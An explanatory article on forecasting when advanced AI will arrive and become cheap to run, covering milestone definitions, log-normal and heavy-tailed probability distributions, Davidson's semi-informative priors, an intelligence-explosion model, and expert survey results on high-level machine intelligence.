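# When advanced AI will arrive and when it will be cheap to run: forecasts and their probability distributions

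## What does a forecast date for advanced AI refer to?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. That level usually matches or exceeds the ability of a capable human worker, and it is most often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost everything people can do. Forecasters ask experts for their judgement, extend a measured trend, or feed estimates into a mathematical model, and many combine these methods.

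Most timelines reach the public as a single year, without saying what would have to happen in that year for the forecaster to be right. The term AGI does little to settle that. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), George Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), and Joscha Bach, who thinks present systems do not qualify because a truly intelligent one would learn from far less text. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick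 limited the term to intellectual work at a computer and judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had almost reached it. Some of this disagreement is about what the machines can do, but a good part of it is about what the term covers.

### Training a system and running it

An AI system costs money to train and then to run. In training, a developer exposes the model to huge amounts of data until it has learnt to do useful things. Running the trained model is called inference, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the process of generating outputs from an input with the knowledge learnt in training. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on trading computing power, treats training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a cost that recurs with every use. From here on, "running cost" means the cost of having a trained system do a piece of work.

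AI companies often charge for that work by the token. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a US government commission on China. If a company charges $10 per million tokens and a system uses 100 million tokens in an hour, that hour costs $1,000. It would cost $1 if the company cut its price to one cent per million tokens, or if the system needed only 100,000 tokens for the same work.

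Developers can also help a system solve harder problems by giving it more computing power while it works, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls inference-time scaling. This makes the system more expensive to run, so a new capability may first appear in a mode that few customers would pay for.

### Three dates

One capability can therefore have several dates. First availability is when a system first shows the capability, whatever it costs to run. Cost parity is when a system does a task for no more than a person would earn for it. Wide deployment is when the capability is used across much of the economy, which takes low cost, enough chips, reliability and willing adopters. The cost gap is the time from first availability until the running cost falls to a stated level.

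Steve Newman gave a plain example in 2023, in *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, an essay on his blog Second Thoughts. Most workers earn between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars an hour. A human-level AI that costs $1,000 an hour to run would be a laboratory curiosity, Newman argues, and the same AI at $1 an hour would transform the economy. Its ability is identical in the two cases. (He put the wait between them at about six years on the trends of the time, and he allowed that an AI well above human level might earn its keep even at $1,000.)

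Each kind of work has its own date for cost parity, because wages differ. A system that works at human speed and costs $100 an hour is cheaper than a specialist who charges $300 an hour, but more expensive than a cashier who earns $15. Parity also depends on speed, so cost per task is a safer comparison than cost per hour. If a person paid $50 an hour needs 30 hours for a job, the wages come to $1,500. A machine that costs $1,000 an hour and finishes in one hour is cheaper, although its hourly rate is twenty times as high. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) typically work at several times human speed on the tasks they complete.

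The dates can also be close together. If the first system with some capability is cheap to run, first availability and cost parity come at the same time, so there is no cost gap.

### What else a date has to specify

Cost is one of ten attributes that Newman thinks a forecaster must pin down before a date for AGI means much.

| Attribute | What the forecaster has to state |
|---|---|
| Cost | What the system costs to run per hour |
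| Availability | Whether there are enough chips, and robot bodies if the work needs them, for a thousand copies, a million or a billion |
| Quality | Whether it matches a mediocre worker, a talented specialist or the best in the world |
| Independence | Whether it works unsupervised or sometimes needs human help |
| Speed | How long it takes over a task, compared with a person |
| Training status | Whether it is ready for the whole range of jobs or still has to learn particular ones |
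| Real-world applicability | Whether it copes with actual workplaces or only passes artificial tests |
| Reliability, safety, security and alignment | Whether it holds up in unusual conditions and under attack, and keeps to its intended purpose |
| Physicality | Whether it has a body, and how skilled that body is |
| Adoption | Whether people actually use it, given regulation, habit and politics |

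Two people can agree on every row of this table and still name different years. In one forecast that Newman discusses, AGI has arrived only when human-level robots, bodies included, are available in mass quantities for less than $25 an hour. Someone else might count a single bodiless intelligence that fills a data centre. If both forecasters expect the data-centre version in 2030, a running cost below $25 an hour in 2035 and robots in mass quantities in 2045, the first will answer 2045 and the second 2030. They expect the same events but set different requirements for cost, availability and physicality. Two people may also both say 2035 when one means a laboratory result and the other means millions of machines at work.

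The availability of an AI system depends on chips, because every running copy needs them. This is easy to overlook because software itself is easy to copy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes a milestone for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Such a system must be able to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, but it only has to be able to do any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. At that rate, all of the country's AI chips would cover about a fifth of the jobs. The milestone could therefore arrive on the forecast date while most remote workers still had their jobs, because there were too few chips to replace them. Scarce chips would also raise the price customers pay above what the system costs to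 run, which is why Newman treats availability and cost as separate questions and leaves price out.

The relevant date depends on which consequence someone is worried about. Newman writes that a few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to design a bioweapon, so for that risk the relevant date is when such systems first become available. For AI that speeds up its own development, the date depends on how many virtual workers that takes and how talented they must be. Massive changes to the whole economy would need many millions of copies, probably with physical bodies.

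### The milestones forecasters use

The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones because the term is so loose. Other forecasters use their own milestones. The milestones differ in whether they set any limit on cost.

The time horizon is a measurement rather than an event. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. A two-hour horizon describes how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and it does not mean the AI can do every two-hour job. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on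 roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The definition has no cost condition, but when Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used the measure in *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the study of dates behind *AI 2027*, they required the AI to finish the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human.

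The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes a cost condition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Covering every task makes this much stricter than cost parity for one job, since machines must undercut people even at the work that pays least. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so HLMI does not require wide deployment. An earlier survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same definition and explained that it included cost because the social consequences would be profound if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively.

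Surveys define HLMI differently, however. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, posted in 2025) reports an older questionnaire in which HLMI meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, at whatever cost. A single survey can also ask for different kinds of dates. Grace and colleagues also asked when 39 separate tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. The task dates therefore refer to first availability, while the HLMI date in the same paper requires low cost.

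The other two milestones concern programming at AI companies, where automation could speed up AI development. Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as a system that lets a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to run 6,000 agents on that 5%. The milestone therefore depends heavily on how much computing power the agents use. A system with all the required skill would not qualify if it needed half of the company's computing power.

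The automated coder is a less demanding successor. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI that could, on its own, do a company's coding as fast as the company's human coders could without AI. A company with such AI would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. The 5% limit on computing power remains, but the AI no longer has to be 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast, so the efficiency requirement is weaker. Both definitions limit the share of computing power and neither mentions wages, so their cost conditions are of a different kind from HLMI's.

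### A forecast as a spread of probability

A forecaster who has fixed the milestone is still uncertain about when it will come. A probability distribution over dates records that uncertainty. For example, she could have ten counters, each worth 10% of the probability, and a row of boxes marked with the coming years. She might put one counter in the box for 2028, three in 2029, two in 2031, and one each in 2033, 2036, 2042 and 2062.

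The heights of the piles are her distribution. With thousands of counters and narrower boxes, their outline would become the smooth curve that forecasters usually draw, which is higher over the dates they think more likely. A cumulative curve shows the running total, which here is one counter by the end of 2028, four by the end of 2029, six by the end of 2031 and nine by the end of 2042. It never falls, and it stays below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen.

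A reader can pick a year on the cumulative curve and find the probability, or pick a probability and find the year. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents the first kind of question and the other half the second kind.

A percentile is a reading of the second kind. The forecaster's 10th percentile is the end of 2028, because one of her ten counters falls by then, and her 90th is the end of 2042, because nine do. The range between them is her 80% interval, which holds eight of the ten counters. One counter falls before it and one after, so she gives a one-in-five chance to a date outside it.

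She could now give any of three years as her headline date. The mode, or most likely value, is 2029, which has the tallest pile. The median, with half the probability on each side, falls in 2031. The mean, which is the average of the ten dates weighted by probability, is 2035. The counter in 2062 strongly affects the mean. If she moved it to 2162, the mean would rise to 2045, but the mode and the median would not change.

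The three values differ because her counters are clustered in the early years and spread thinly over the later ones. Statisticians call this shape skewed, and the log-normal distribution is a common example. Published forecasts often have this shape. In December 2025, Lifland gave his own view of when AI would automate coding, in the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's new model. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median was mid-2032 and his 90th percentile was 2085. His median is therefore five years after his 10th percentile but more than fifty years before his 90th.

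The same shape explains a frequent confusion about *AI 2027*. All the model-based forecasts that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 had 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder. One of them, an aggregate from forecasters at the company FutureSearch, had a median of 2032 and an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050.

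## Why do forecasters use log-normal and other skewed distributions?

The time until AI reaches a milestone can't be negative but can be very long, so forecasters use distributions with a long right tail. The log-normal is a common choice for arrival dates and for the inputs to simulations of AI progress because it has this shape and needs only two parameters. Forecasters also use other skewed distributions, such as the gamma, which analysts have fitted to survey answers. Several of these distributions can give similar probabilities for the next ten years but very different ones for the next hundred.

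### What makes a waiting time log-normal

A positive quantity T has a log-normal distribution if its natural logarithm, ln T, has a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. The mean of ln T is μ (mu), and its standard deviation, which measures the spread, is σ (sigma). Plotted against years rather than their logarithm, the curve rises steeply to an early peak, then falls slowly.

A normal distribution over the number of years until a system arrives often gives the absurd result that the system may have arrived in the past. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has an even chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance of arriving within 18. The normal distribution with those two values has a standard deviation of about 10 years, so it puts 31% of its probability on dates that have already passed. A log-normal distribution puts no probability on past dates.

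Forecasters also use log-normal distributions because errors in their estimates can multiply. Suppose the wait equals the amount of work that remains, times the years one team needs per unit of work, divided by the number of teams. An error of a factor of two in any of these makes the estimated wait wrong by a factor of two. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, and the sum of many independent uncertain terms tends towards a normal distribution, so the product tends towards a log-normal one.

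The spreads combine in a simple way, because the squares of the σ values add up. If each of the three factors has an 80% interval that reaches a factor of 2.1 either side of its median, the wait has a σ of 1 and an 80% interval that reaches a factor of 3.6 either side. (The factor would be about 9 if all three errors always pushed the wait in the same direction.)

The factors in this argument may not be independent, since a collapse in funding could slow everything at once. The date may also not be a product of these factors. Suppose the computing power a capability needs is unknown and has a log-normal distribution, and the available computing power grows by the same percentage every year. The arrival date then depends on the logarithm of the computing power needed, so the date has a normal distribution.

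### From an 80% interval to a curve

Few people can state their μ and σ, but most can name an early date and a late one. Let a be the 10th percentile of the wait and b the 90th. In any normal distribution these percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, which gives

μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2

σ = (ln b − ln a) / 2.56

The median is e^μ, which equals √(ab), the geometric mean of the interval's ends, a and b. For an interval from 1.4 to 18 years, the median is √(1.4 × 18), or about 5 years, and σ is about 1. The interval's midpoint is 9.7 years, nearly twice the median.

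The other quantities also follow from μ and σ:

- The mode is e^(μ−σ²).
- The mean is e^(μ+σ²/2).
- The probability of arrival by the mode is Φ(−σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The last formula holds because the mode lies σ² below the middle of the bell on the logarithmic scale, which is σ standard deviations.

With a median of 5 years and σ = 1, the mode (the most likely moment) is 5/e ≈ 1.8 years, and the mean is 5√e ≈ 8.2 years. The event has only a 16% chance of happening by the mode. In the table, the median stays at 5 years and σ varies.

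| σ | Mode | Mean | 80% interval | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 2.6 to 9.5 years | 31% |
| 1 | 1.8 years | 8.2 years | 1.4 to 18 years | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 years | 15.4 years | 0.7 to 34 years | 7% |

If a forecaster using a log-normal distribution becomes less certain but keeps the same median, her most likely date moves earlier and her average date moves later. At σ = 1.5, the most likely date comes before the 10th percentile.

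### Updating as the years pass

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. At time t, it equals the probability density divided by the probability that the event has not happened by then.

In the 5-year example, the hazard rate is about 6% a year at six months and 12% at one year. It peaks at 17% just after year three, then falls to 16% at year five, 13% at year ten and 9% at year twenty. This rise and fall is typical of the log-normal. The rate starts low because very short waits are unlikely. It eventually falls because a long wait without an arrival is evidence that the problem is one of the harder ones.

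Toby Ord's figures for another forecaster show the same pattern. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord divides up the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, by American presidential term. Kokotajlo gives transformative AI a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still. If it does not arrive in the current term, the chance for the next is 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49%. If it does not arrive then either, the chance for the following term is 13 out of 37, or 35%. (The first figure covers only what was left of a term, which exaggerates the rise.)

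To update a distribution only on the fact that nothing has arrived yet, a forecaster removes the part that has passed and scales up the rest to total 100%. After five years in the example, half of the original probability is left, so the new median is the old 75th percentile, 9.8 years from the start, and the median remaining wait is 4.8 years. After ten years, 24% is left, the new median is 16 years from the start, and the median remaining wait is 6.0 years.

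Five years of waiting thus shorten the forecast remaining wait by only 0.2 years, and another five lengthen it. Someone who said "about five years" at the start could say it again five years later without having changed her model or made a mistake. A forecaster with a bad model would also keep postponing the date, so repeated postponement doesn't show whether a forecaster's model is good or bad. In practice, forecasters learn more than whether the event has happened, and visible progress can shorten their estimate of the remaining wait.

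### The start of the clock

A log-normal forecast depends on its starting date. The 5-year example measures the wait from today. Suppose a second forecaster accepts the same 80% interval, from 1.4 to 18 years ahead, but measures from ten years ago because she thinks serious work began then. Her interval runs from 11.4 to 28 years after that date. Its geometric mean is 17.9 years, so her median is 7.9 years from today instead of 5. Her σ is only 0.35, and her mode is 5.8 years from today instead of 1.8.

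About 5% of the forecaster's probability falls in the ten years that have already passed, so she has to remove it and rescale the rest. The earlier the date she counts from, the more symmetric the curve becomes and the closer its median moves to 9.7 years, the midpoint of the interval. Two people who give the same interval can therefore have medians that differ by years, only because one counts from today and the other from the beginning of the research.

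### Curves with other mechanisms

All the curves in the next table have a median of 5 years. They differ in the process that produces the wait.

| Distribution | Process | Hazard rate | Arrival within 1 year | Still waiting after 20 years | Still waiting after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | Many uncertain factors multiply | Rises, then falls | 5.4% | 8.3% | 0.14% |
| Exponential | A known, constant chance every year | Constant | 12.9% | 6.3% | 0.0001% |
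| Gamma, two stages | Two steps in a row, each with the same known, constant chance | Rises, then levels off | 4.5% | 0.9% | Practically zero |
| Weibull, shape 2 | A chance that grows in proportion to the time elapsed | Rises without limit | 2.7% | 0.002% | Practically zero |
| Log-logistic, shape 1 | A constant chance of unknown size | Falls from the start | 16.7% | 20% | 4.8% |

With an exponential distribution, the median remaining wait stays at 5 years however long the wait has already lasted, just as past losses don't change a lottery player's odds. With the two-stage gamma, a longer wait makes it more likely that the first step is complete, so the median remaining wait falls towards 2.1 years. A Weibull distribution has a rising hazard rate if its shape parameter is above 1, which suits a field whose resources keep growing, and a falling one if it is below 1, which suits a problem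 that looks harder the longer it goes unsolved. A shape of exactly 1 gives the exponential distribution.

Participants in an online discussion, *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. “log-normal”) to use for AGI timelines?*, disagreed about how steeply the hazard rate should rise. One assumed that the chance of AGI grows with the available computing power, which grows exponentially. He concluded that AGI would become nearly certain a few years after its probability reached 50%, and suggested 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. Another replied that nobody knows the growth rate that well. Averaging over a wide range of growth rates gives a much broader curve, which would be very unlikely to reach 99% by 2040. The reply seems right, and it applies to every curve in the table that assumes a known rate.

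### When the yearly chance is unknown

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, bases its forecast on an unknown rate. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they know how much effort has gone into AI since 1956 and that AGI has not arrived, but know nothing about how close it is. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He is therefore forecasting when AI will reach cost parity across all such work, not when it will first be available.

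Davidson begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is assumed to be equally likely. After N failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(N + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, this gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. But applied in 1956, when the field was founded, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which Davidson considers far too high.

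To fix this, he bases the chance of success in the first trial on historical comparisons. One is a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientists set for their fields and reached, in a median time of 75 years. He settles on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. He also chooses how fast that chance should fall after failures, using a number he calls "virtual successes". Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research institute that studies AI trends, gives an example that starts from a chance of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

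Davidson mostly uses one virtual success. The chance of AGI in the year after n failures is then 1/(300 + n), and the chance of still waiting after n years is 299/(299 + n), which is about 50% after 300 years of effort, 33% after 600 and 20% after 1,200. (The log-logistic row of the table has the same formula, with 5 in place of 299.) For large n, the chance of still waiting is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tail is far heavier than the log-normal's. The expected wait is infinite because the sum of these chances over all years grows without limit.

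The distribution has a heavy tail because the true yearly chance of success may be tiny. Each year without success makes that more likely, which lengthens the forecast of the remaining wait. The median wait was 299 years in 1956, and after 64 years without success the median remaining wait was 363 years.

With the central value and calendar years as trials, this calculation gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Defining trials by growth in total research effort raises the chance to 8%, and defining them by growth in computing power raises it to 15%, because both were growing fast, so each year contained more trials. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises Davidson's high estimate with calendar years from 9% to 12%. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

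On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the same explainer called the method useless because there is no clear "first trial" of AGI and no sensible probability to assign to it. Davidson concedes that research is not a series of independent attempts. He compared his results with models in which several steps must happen in sequence, and found that the yearly probabilities agreed within a factor of two after a few decades. By then, in those models, only one step may remain. This comparison answers the objection to the curve's shape better than the objection to its inputs, which Davidson himself describes as highly subjective.

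The larger limitation is that the method ignores evidence about how capable AI systems are. It counts each year since 2021 as one more failure, however much the systems improved that year. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately, because he meant the result as a starting point to be combined with it. The 8% estimate for 2036 is therefore a poor guide to current odds, but the reasoning about the tail still holds for anyone unsure whether the problem is hard or extremely hard.

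### Counting breakthroughs

Forecasters can also estimate how many breakthroughs are missing. The negative binomial distribution describes how many trials it takes to reach a given number of successes, much as the gamma distribution describes how long it takes to complete several stages. Requiring several breakthroughs makes very early arrival unlikely. If AGI needs one breakthrough with a 1-in-60 chance each month, it has an 18% chance of arriving in the first year. If it needs three, each with a 1-in-20 chance per month, the average wait is still 60 months, but the chance of arrival in the first year is only 2%.

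Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, uses a more flexible version in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a study of how expectations of AI affect interest rates. He lets both the number of breakthroughs and the chance of achieving them vary, and fits the curve to published forecasts. He suggests the advantage is that people can build a distribution from any views they have about how many breakthroughs are missing and how hard each one is.

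The result depends heavily on whether the remaining requirements for AGI are independent. Davidson tried a version with several separate requirements, each given the optimistic 50% chance of being met in the first year and all still unmet after 64 years of effort. With one requirement left, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. With two it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. The model treats the failure to meet each requirement as separate evidence about a separate problem. If one missing idea would meet all three requirements, 0.8% is much too low.

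### Mixtures of scenarios and the chance of "never"

Many forecasters consider two or more scenarios. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a fast scenario, in which present methods are enough and the median wait is 3 years, and a slow one, in which present methods lack something and the median wait is 20 years. If each is log-normal with σ = 0.5, the combined curve has two peaks, and its median, just under 8 years, falls near the bottom of the dip between them. If 8 years pass without an arrival, the fast scenario's weight falls from 50% to about 2.5%, and the median remaining wait is about 12 years. A single log-normal with a σ of 1 or less cannot reproduce such an abrupt change.

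Davidson applies the same correction to his competing versions of the yearly-chance model. In one case, he first gave equal weight to a version based on calendar years and a more optimistic one based on computing power. Because AGI had not arrived by 2020, the optimistic version's weight fell from 50% to 23%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 13% to 8.3%.

A forecast may include the possibility that the event never happens. Maresca's probabilities may add up to less than 100% for this reason, and he counts anything beyond 60 years as "never". Davidson's central estimate includes an initial 10% probability that AGI is impossible. Any chance of "never" makes the average wait infinite and leaves the average arrival date undefined, because some outcomes have no date.

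The distribution still has a median as long as "never" has less than half of the probability. If the 5-year example has a 20% chance of "never", the median becomes 6.9 years, and there is no 90th percentile because the total chance of arrival is only 80%. If ten years then pass without an arrival, the probability of "never" rises from 20% to 51%.

### Are the log-normal's tails too thin?

One participant in a discussion of distribution families called the log-normal a good first guess but thought its tails were too thin at both ends. He suggested heavier-tailed alternatives, including the log-logistic.

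Someone who knows only a forecaster's median and 80% interval cannot tell how likely she thinks the extremes are. For example, a log-logistic curve with a shape parameter of 1.71 has the same median and 80% interval as the log-normal in the 5-year example, but it gives a 0.6% chance of still waiting after a century, while the log-normal gives 0.14%. It also gives a 1.9% chance of arrival within six months, compared with 1.1% for the log-normal. For arrival within one month, the log-logistic gives 0.09% and the log-normal 0.002%, a difference of about forty times.

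Whether a distribution gives the near future too little probability depends on the milestone. If the milestone is clearly several steps away, a tiny chance for next month is correct, and Davidson lists giving the next few years too much probability as a fault of his own method. If the milestone is vague, or a company could already have reached it internally, a chance of 1 in 50,000 is far too low. Jensen Huang, for example, has already claimed that AGI has arrived, based on a loose definition.

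The objection is stronger for late dates. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for automated coding had a 90th percentile of 2085. A log-normal distribution with the same 10th percentile and median, measured from the day of the forecast, has a 90th percentile of about 2054. His distribution is skewed toward later dates even on a logarithmic scale, so a log-normal that matches his early dates understates the probability he gives to a long wait.

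The choice of distribution may not matter much for a decision about the next ten years. The participant who raised the objection guessed that the best possible forecast would beat any simple curve by only one or two bits, giving two to four times as much probability to what actually happens. Davidson also argues that his inputs affect his results for 2036 much more than his choice of distribution does. But that choice largely determines the probability of waiting many decades, and it determines whether the distribution has a mean.

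### How an uncertain growth rate makes the expected wait infinite

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derive a very heavy tail from a model of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that makes AI systems better. In the basic version, capability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε)

Here ε (epsilon) measures how much the gains from a growing AI workforce exceed the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If ε is above zero, growth accelerates so fast that A reaches infinity in a finite time, 1/(εg), where g is the present growth rate. With ε = 0.39 and g equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, that time is 16.65 months.

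Li and colleagues replace the smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random and multiply capability. This turns the single date into a distribution, which is wider when the improvements are larger. The 90% range for the wait until the explosion is 15.5 to 17.9 months if each improvement adds 1% to capability, and 9.7 to 31.9 months if each doubles it. For one spread of improvement sizes, the wait has exactly a gamma distribution. As long as ε is known, a very long wait is extremely unlikely, because the tail falls off exponentially.

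The heavy tail appears when ε is uncertain. The wait 1/(εg) exceeds t only if ε is smaller than 1/(gt). If the forecaster's probability curve for ε has a positive height at zero, the probability that ε lies between zero and 1/(gt) is roughly that height divided by gt, so the chance of still waiting shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Li and colleagues prove that this also holds in the random version with equal-sized improvements. The expected wait is infinite even though the explosion is certain whenever ε is above zero.

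They illustrate this with a published estimate of the returns to AI research that spans the threshold, with about 74% of the probability on the side where an explosion occurs. If one occurs, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7.4% chance that it takes more than ten. Waits of 10 to 20 years add about six months to the mean, waits of 20 to 40 years add another six, and so does every further doubling, so the mean is infinite. They chose a log-normal distribution for the returns, which shows that a log-normal input can produce an arrival time with a much heavier tail than a log-normal.

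The same mechanism produces the heavy tail in Davidson's report, where the yearly chance of success, rather than a growth exponent, could be close to zero. This explains why heavy tails keep appearing in models that otherwise have little in common.

The model makes strong assumptions. AI does all the research from the start, so the wait excludes the time until research is automated. Every improvement is positive and independent of the others, ε never changes, and shortages of computing power or data never slow progress. Li and colleagues describe their figures as illustrations, not forecasts. They also show that, in the versions of the model with delayed feedback, any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents the explosion, although growth can still be extremely fast.

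The infinite mean also depends on the probability at a single point. If a forecaster could rule out values of ε below 0.1, the wait in the smooth version would be at most about 65 months at the same present growth rate, and the long tail would disappear.

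## When do surveyed experts expect AI that is better and cheaper than people?

Many forecasters take the dates for their curves from surveys of AI researchers. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times for the research project AI Impacts. Its main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people, so the answers are not forecasts of when machines will first be better at any cost.

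| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Later than 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last column comes from a separate question, about occupations instead of tasks. For HLMI, respondents had to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and small corrections to the data and code later changed it to 2060.

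AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the fourth survey, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

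The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues. If these researchers expect faster progress than their academic colleagues, as the heads of their companies do, having too few of them makes the survey's date too late. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work on it, which would make the date too early.

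The combined 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2022 forecast had put the 10% date at 2029.

Most of the shift in the 50% date happened between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The expected waits for HLMI and for full automation each fell by more than a third in that year. Dates for concrete tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 tasks it moved later. Grace and colleagues checked whether the larger number of venues in 2023 had changed the results and found no notable effect.

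### Every task or every occupation

In the survey, full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI has the same cost condition, and respondents were told to ignore adoption in both cases, yet in 2023 the 50% date for full automation was 69 years later than the 50% date for HLMI. The 10% dates were ten years apart, with 2037 for full automation and 2027 for HLMI.

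Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation more cheaply too, or be close to it. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expect the world to have AI that does everything better than people and then make little use of it for several generations, even while that AI does the AI research. The survey's instructions excluded adoption, so slow adoption should not explain the wait.

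Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or taken adoption into account despite instructions not to.

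The gap matters to anyone who wants a date for cheap AI, although none of these explanations is about cost. If respondents had carefully worked out when machines would do every task more cheaply than people, including the worst-paid tasks, they should have given similar dates for occupations. It seems more likely that they were picturing human-level AI in general and that the question's wording changed what they pictured.

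The occupations that respondents expected to be automated last also suggest that they gave little thought to cost. They named computer and mathematical jobs most often (91 times), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). Much of this work is well paid, so a machine could be expensive and still cost less than the people who do it. Respondents apparently named these jobs because they thought them difficult or knew them best. This is weak evidence, since someone who had thought hard about running costs might have named the same jobs. A better test would be to give half of the respondents the HLMI definition without the words "and more cheaply". If both halves gave the same dates, the cost condition would have had no effect on the answers.

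### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The form of the question also changes the answer. In 2023, half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until each was reached. The other half received three waiting times, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the probability for each. Respondents with a settled distribution in mind would give the same curve either way.

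In practice the curves are far apart. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, in the raw answers, the median respondent who filled in years expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The median respondent who filled in probabilities gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation |
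|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

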